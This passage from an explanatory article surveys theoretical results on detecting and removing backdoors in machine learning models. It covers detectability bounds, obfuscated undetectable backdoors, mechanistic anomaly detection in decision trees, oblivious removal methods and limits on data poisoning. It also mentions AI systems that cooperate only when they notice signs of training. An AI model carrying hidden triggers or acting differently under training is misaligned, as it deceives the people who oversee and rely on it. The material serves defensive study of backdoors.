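The defender learns a replacement for the suspect function. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the attacker may change one input in a million. The defender draws a sample of about 200,000 random inputs, records the suspect function's outputs, and uses them to predict the output for the input being checked. Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an input that the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. By the calculation in the proof, this procedure fails at most about 0.15% of the time.

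A rarer change is easier to detect because functions in an inflexible class can't easily make an exception for one input. A function that does so must be unusual, and a replacement learned from ordinary answers will probably lack the exception. If the VC dimension were 100,000, the same calculation would give no guarantee. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the guarantee applies only to extremely rare changes.

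The general strategy also takes exponential time. If an efficient learning algorithm exists for the class, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The reverse is not true, as Christiano and colleagues show with a rather artificial class of random functions. Nobody can learn this class efficiently, but any two of its functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot make a small change.

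Efficient defence is impossible for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits if one-way functions exist and programs can be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so thoroughly that the code doesn't reveal which of two equivalent programs it came from. Under these assumptions, some circuits in the class defeat every efficient detector, which can't do noticeably better than a coin toss even when given the complete circuit and the trigger. The proof doesn't show that a typical circuit, or a typical trained network, would do the same.

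### Defence by looking at the mechanism

Decision trees can be defended without learning a replacement. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and outputs the value at the leaf it reaches. Christiano and colleagues' detector counts these tests and raises an alarm if there are too many.

Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, its inputs are random strings of bits, and the attacker may change its answer on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. If the original tree f reaches its answer on the trigger after a questions and the backdoored tree f\* after b, the two trees also disagree on every input that matches the trigger on those bits. At least one input in 2^(a+b) matches, so a + b must be at least 60 and one of the two paths must have at least 30 questions. The chance that a random input follows such a long path in the original tree is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million, so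 a long path almost certainly belongs to the backdoored tree.

This is a simple case of mechanistic anomaly detection, since the detector examines how the tree reached its answer. The idea is hard to extend. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that gives a different output from a simpler one on only one input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate in the formula (a point where it combines two values) receives every possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time. The trigger therefore produces no unusual combination at any single gate. A detector that checks the parts of a network separately could miss a trigger for the same reason.

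The game is also an imperfect model of the danger that most concerns Christiano and colleagues, an AI system that cooperates only when it notices signs of training. No attacker has to make that behaviour work for a randomly chosen input, so the guarantees may not carry over. The researchers also doubt that learning a replacement would help, because the training that produced the behaviour once might produce it again.

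### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defence can try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. Two of the researchers behind the undetectable backdoors later worked on such a defence with two others. Their paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), starts from a method that computer scientists developed in the 1980s to correct faulty programs.

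Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so that it starts again at 0 after 99, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To compute 20 + 30 safely, a user picks a random number, say 47, and asks for 20 + 47 = 67 and 30 − 47 = 83. The user then asks for 67 + 83, which gives 50. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many random numbers is almost certainly right, even though the user never learns which questions the program gets wrong.

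A similar method works for a model if the true answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose the right answer is 2x + 1 for x between 0 and 10, but the supplier has made the model answer 100 at x = 5. The defender queries the model at x = 2 and x = 8 and gets 5 and 17. The line through those two points gives 11 at x = 5. Repeating this with other pairs and taking the median protects against an occasional corrupted answer. Random smoothing, by contrast, uses the model's answers at points close to x = 5, and the supplier could have corrupted all of those.

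Goldwasser and colleagues prove that removal is possible for three classes of function:

| The true answers are close to | What the defender obtains | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs | A whole clean model | Needs some correctly labelled examples |
| A linear function of n measurements | One clean answer at a time | Small errors can grow roughly n-fold |
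| A polynomial of degree d in n measurements | One clean answer at a time | Small errors can grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)^d |

A Fourier-heavy function is a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight that is not too small. Each pattern depends on whether the number of "yes" values among certain inputs is even or odd. These functions include shallow decision trees and functions of only a few inputs. Any accurate model must contain the same patterns, even if it has a backdoor. The defender uses the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then measures their weights again on independent examples, so the finished model no longer depends on the supplier's choices.

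The growth of errors can make the other two methods impractical. For a polynomial of degree 3 in ten measurements, errors can grow by a factor of roughly 90³, or 729,000, so the suspect model would have to be extremely accurate for the corrected answers to be useful. For linear functions, a better method reduces the factor from about n to about n^(9/10), but for 1,000 measurements that is still about 500, ignoring constants. This method requires some labelled examples and assumes that any noise in the true answers is harmless.

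All three proofs assume that the attacker does not control the true answers or the distribution of inputs. Their only assumption about the suspect model is that it is accurate on average, which the defender can test. The proofs guarantee essentially the same answer a clean model would give. That answer may still be wrong for a particular customer, because clean models also make mistakes.

The inputs must also be spread evenly over a known range. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or answering letters comes close to any of the three classes. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask whether there are broader classes that are common in real data.

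### A limit on what poisoned data can hide

A recent result favours the defender when the attacker can only poison data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines whether such an attacker could teach a model a trigger rule that the defender has no feasible way to work out. The trigger is a general rule, such as a writing style, so blocking individual phrases would not be enough.

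Kaneko proves that an attacker cannot teach a model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, if information about the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples and the defender has as many labelled examples from the same distribution. The defender can then learn the rule by repeating the training. The undetectable backdoors of 2022 avoid this limit because the supplier tampers with the random numbers or the model itself.

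Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. When a rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Neither did better than chance when Kaneko used a rule designed to be infeasible to learn.

The proof covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has one. It assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which the bank would probably obtain only after investigating a fraud. It doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, as in many clean-label attacks.

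### How far the proofs apply in practice

These proofs show what the best possible attacker or defender could do under stated conditions. They don't give the probability that a downloaded model has an undetectable backdoor, and people can reasonably disagree about how much the results matter now.

One view is that the theoretical limits on detection matter little. Known attackers have succeeded with stolen passwords and malicious packages, so they have had little need for cryptography. Backdoors that researchers plant in language models often leave traces in the weights or activations. The strongest result of 2022 covers networks with one hidden layer, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuit. A detector can be useful against the attacks people actually use even if a better attack would defeat it.

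The opposite view starts from the fact that whoever publishes a model controls its weights, its code and every random number used in training. The query-only result applies to any classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues think their method is simple enough to be a practical attack. A bank that uses a model through an online service can only query it. Kaneko also cites work from 2024 in which researchers wrote a backdoor with a secret key directly into a model's weights. Researchers have mostly tested detectors on attacks not designed to evade them, so good results are weak evidence that a detector would catch a skilled supplier's backdoor.

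Each view seems right about a different kind of attacker. An attacker who can only plant poisoned web pages controls too little to use the 2022 constructions, though a natural-looking trigger could still defeat a detector. Dishonest suppliers with expertise in cryptography are probably rare, but a clean scan would be weak evidence that such a supplier had not tampered with a model. The encouraging proofs are just as hard to apply to language models, because these models are very flexible and nobody knows a simple class of functions that describes what they do.

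A defender may also have information that the proofs assume they lack. Christiano and colleagues point out that anyone with the key used to build the circuit could easily find their hidden trigger. They suggest that a defender with access to the whole training process, including the data, might similarly be able to find a trigger that is hidden in the finished network. A bank that trained its own model could keep records of that process, but one that downloads a model usually gets only the weights.
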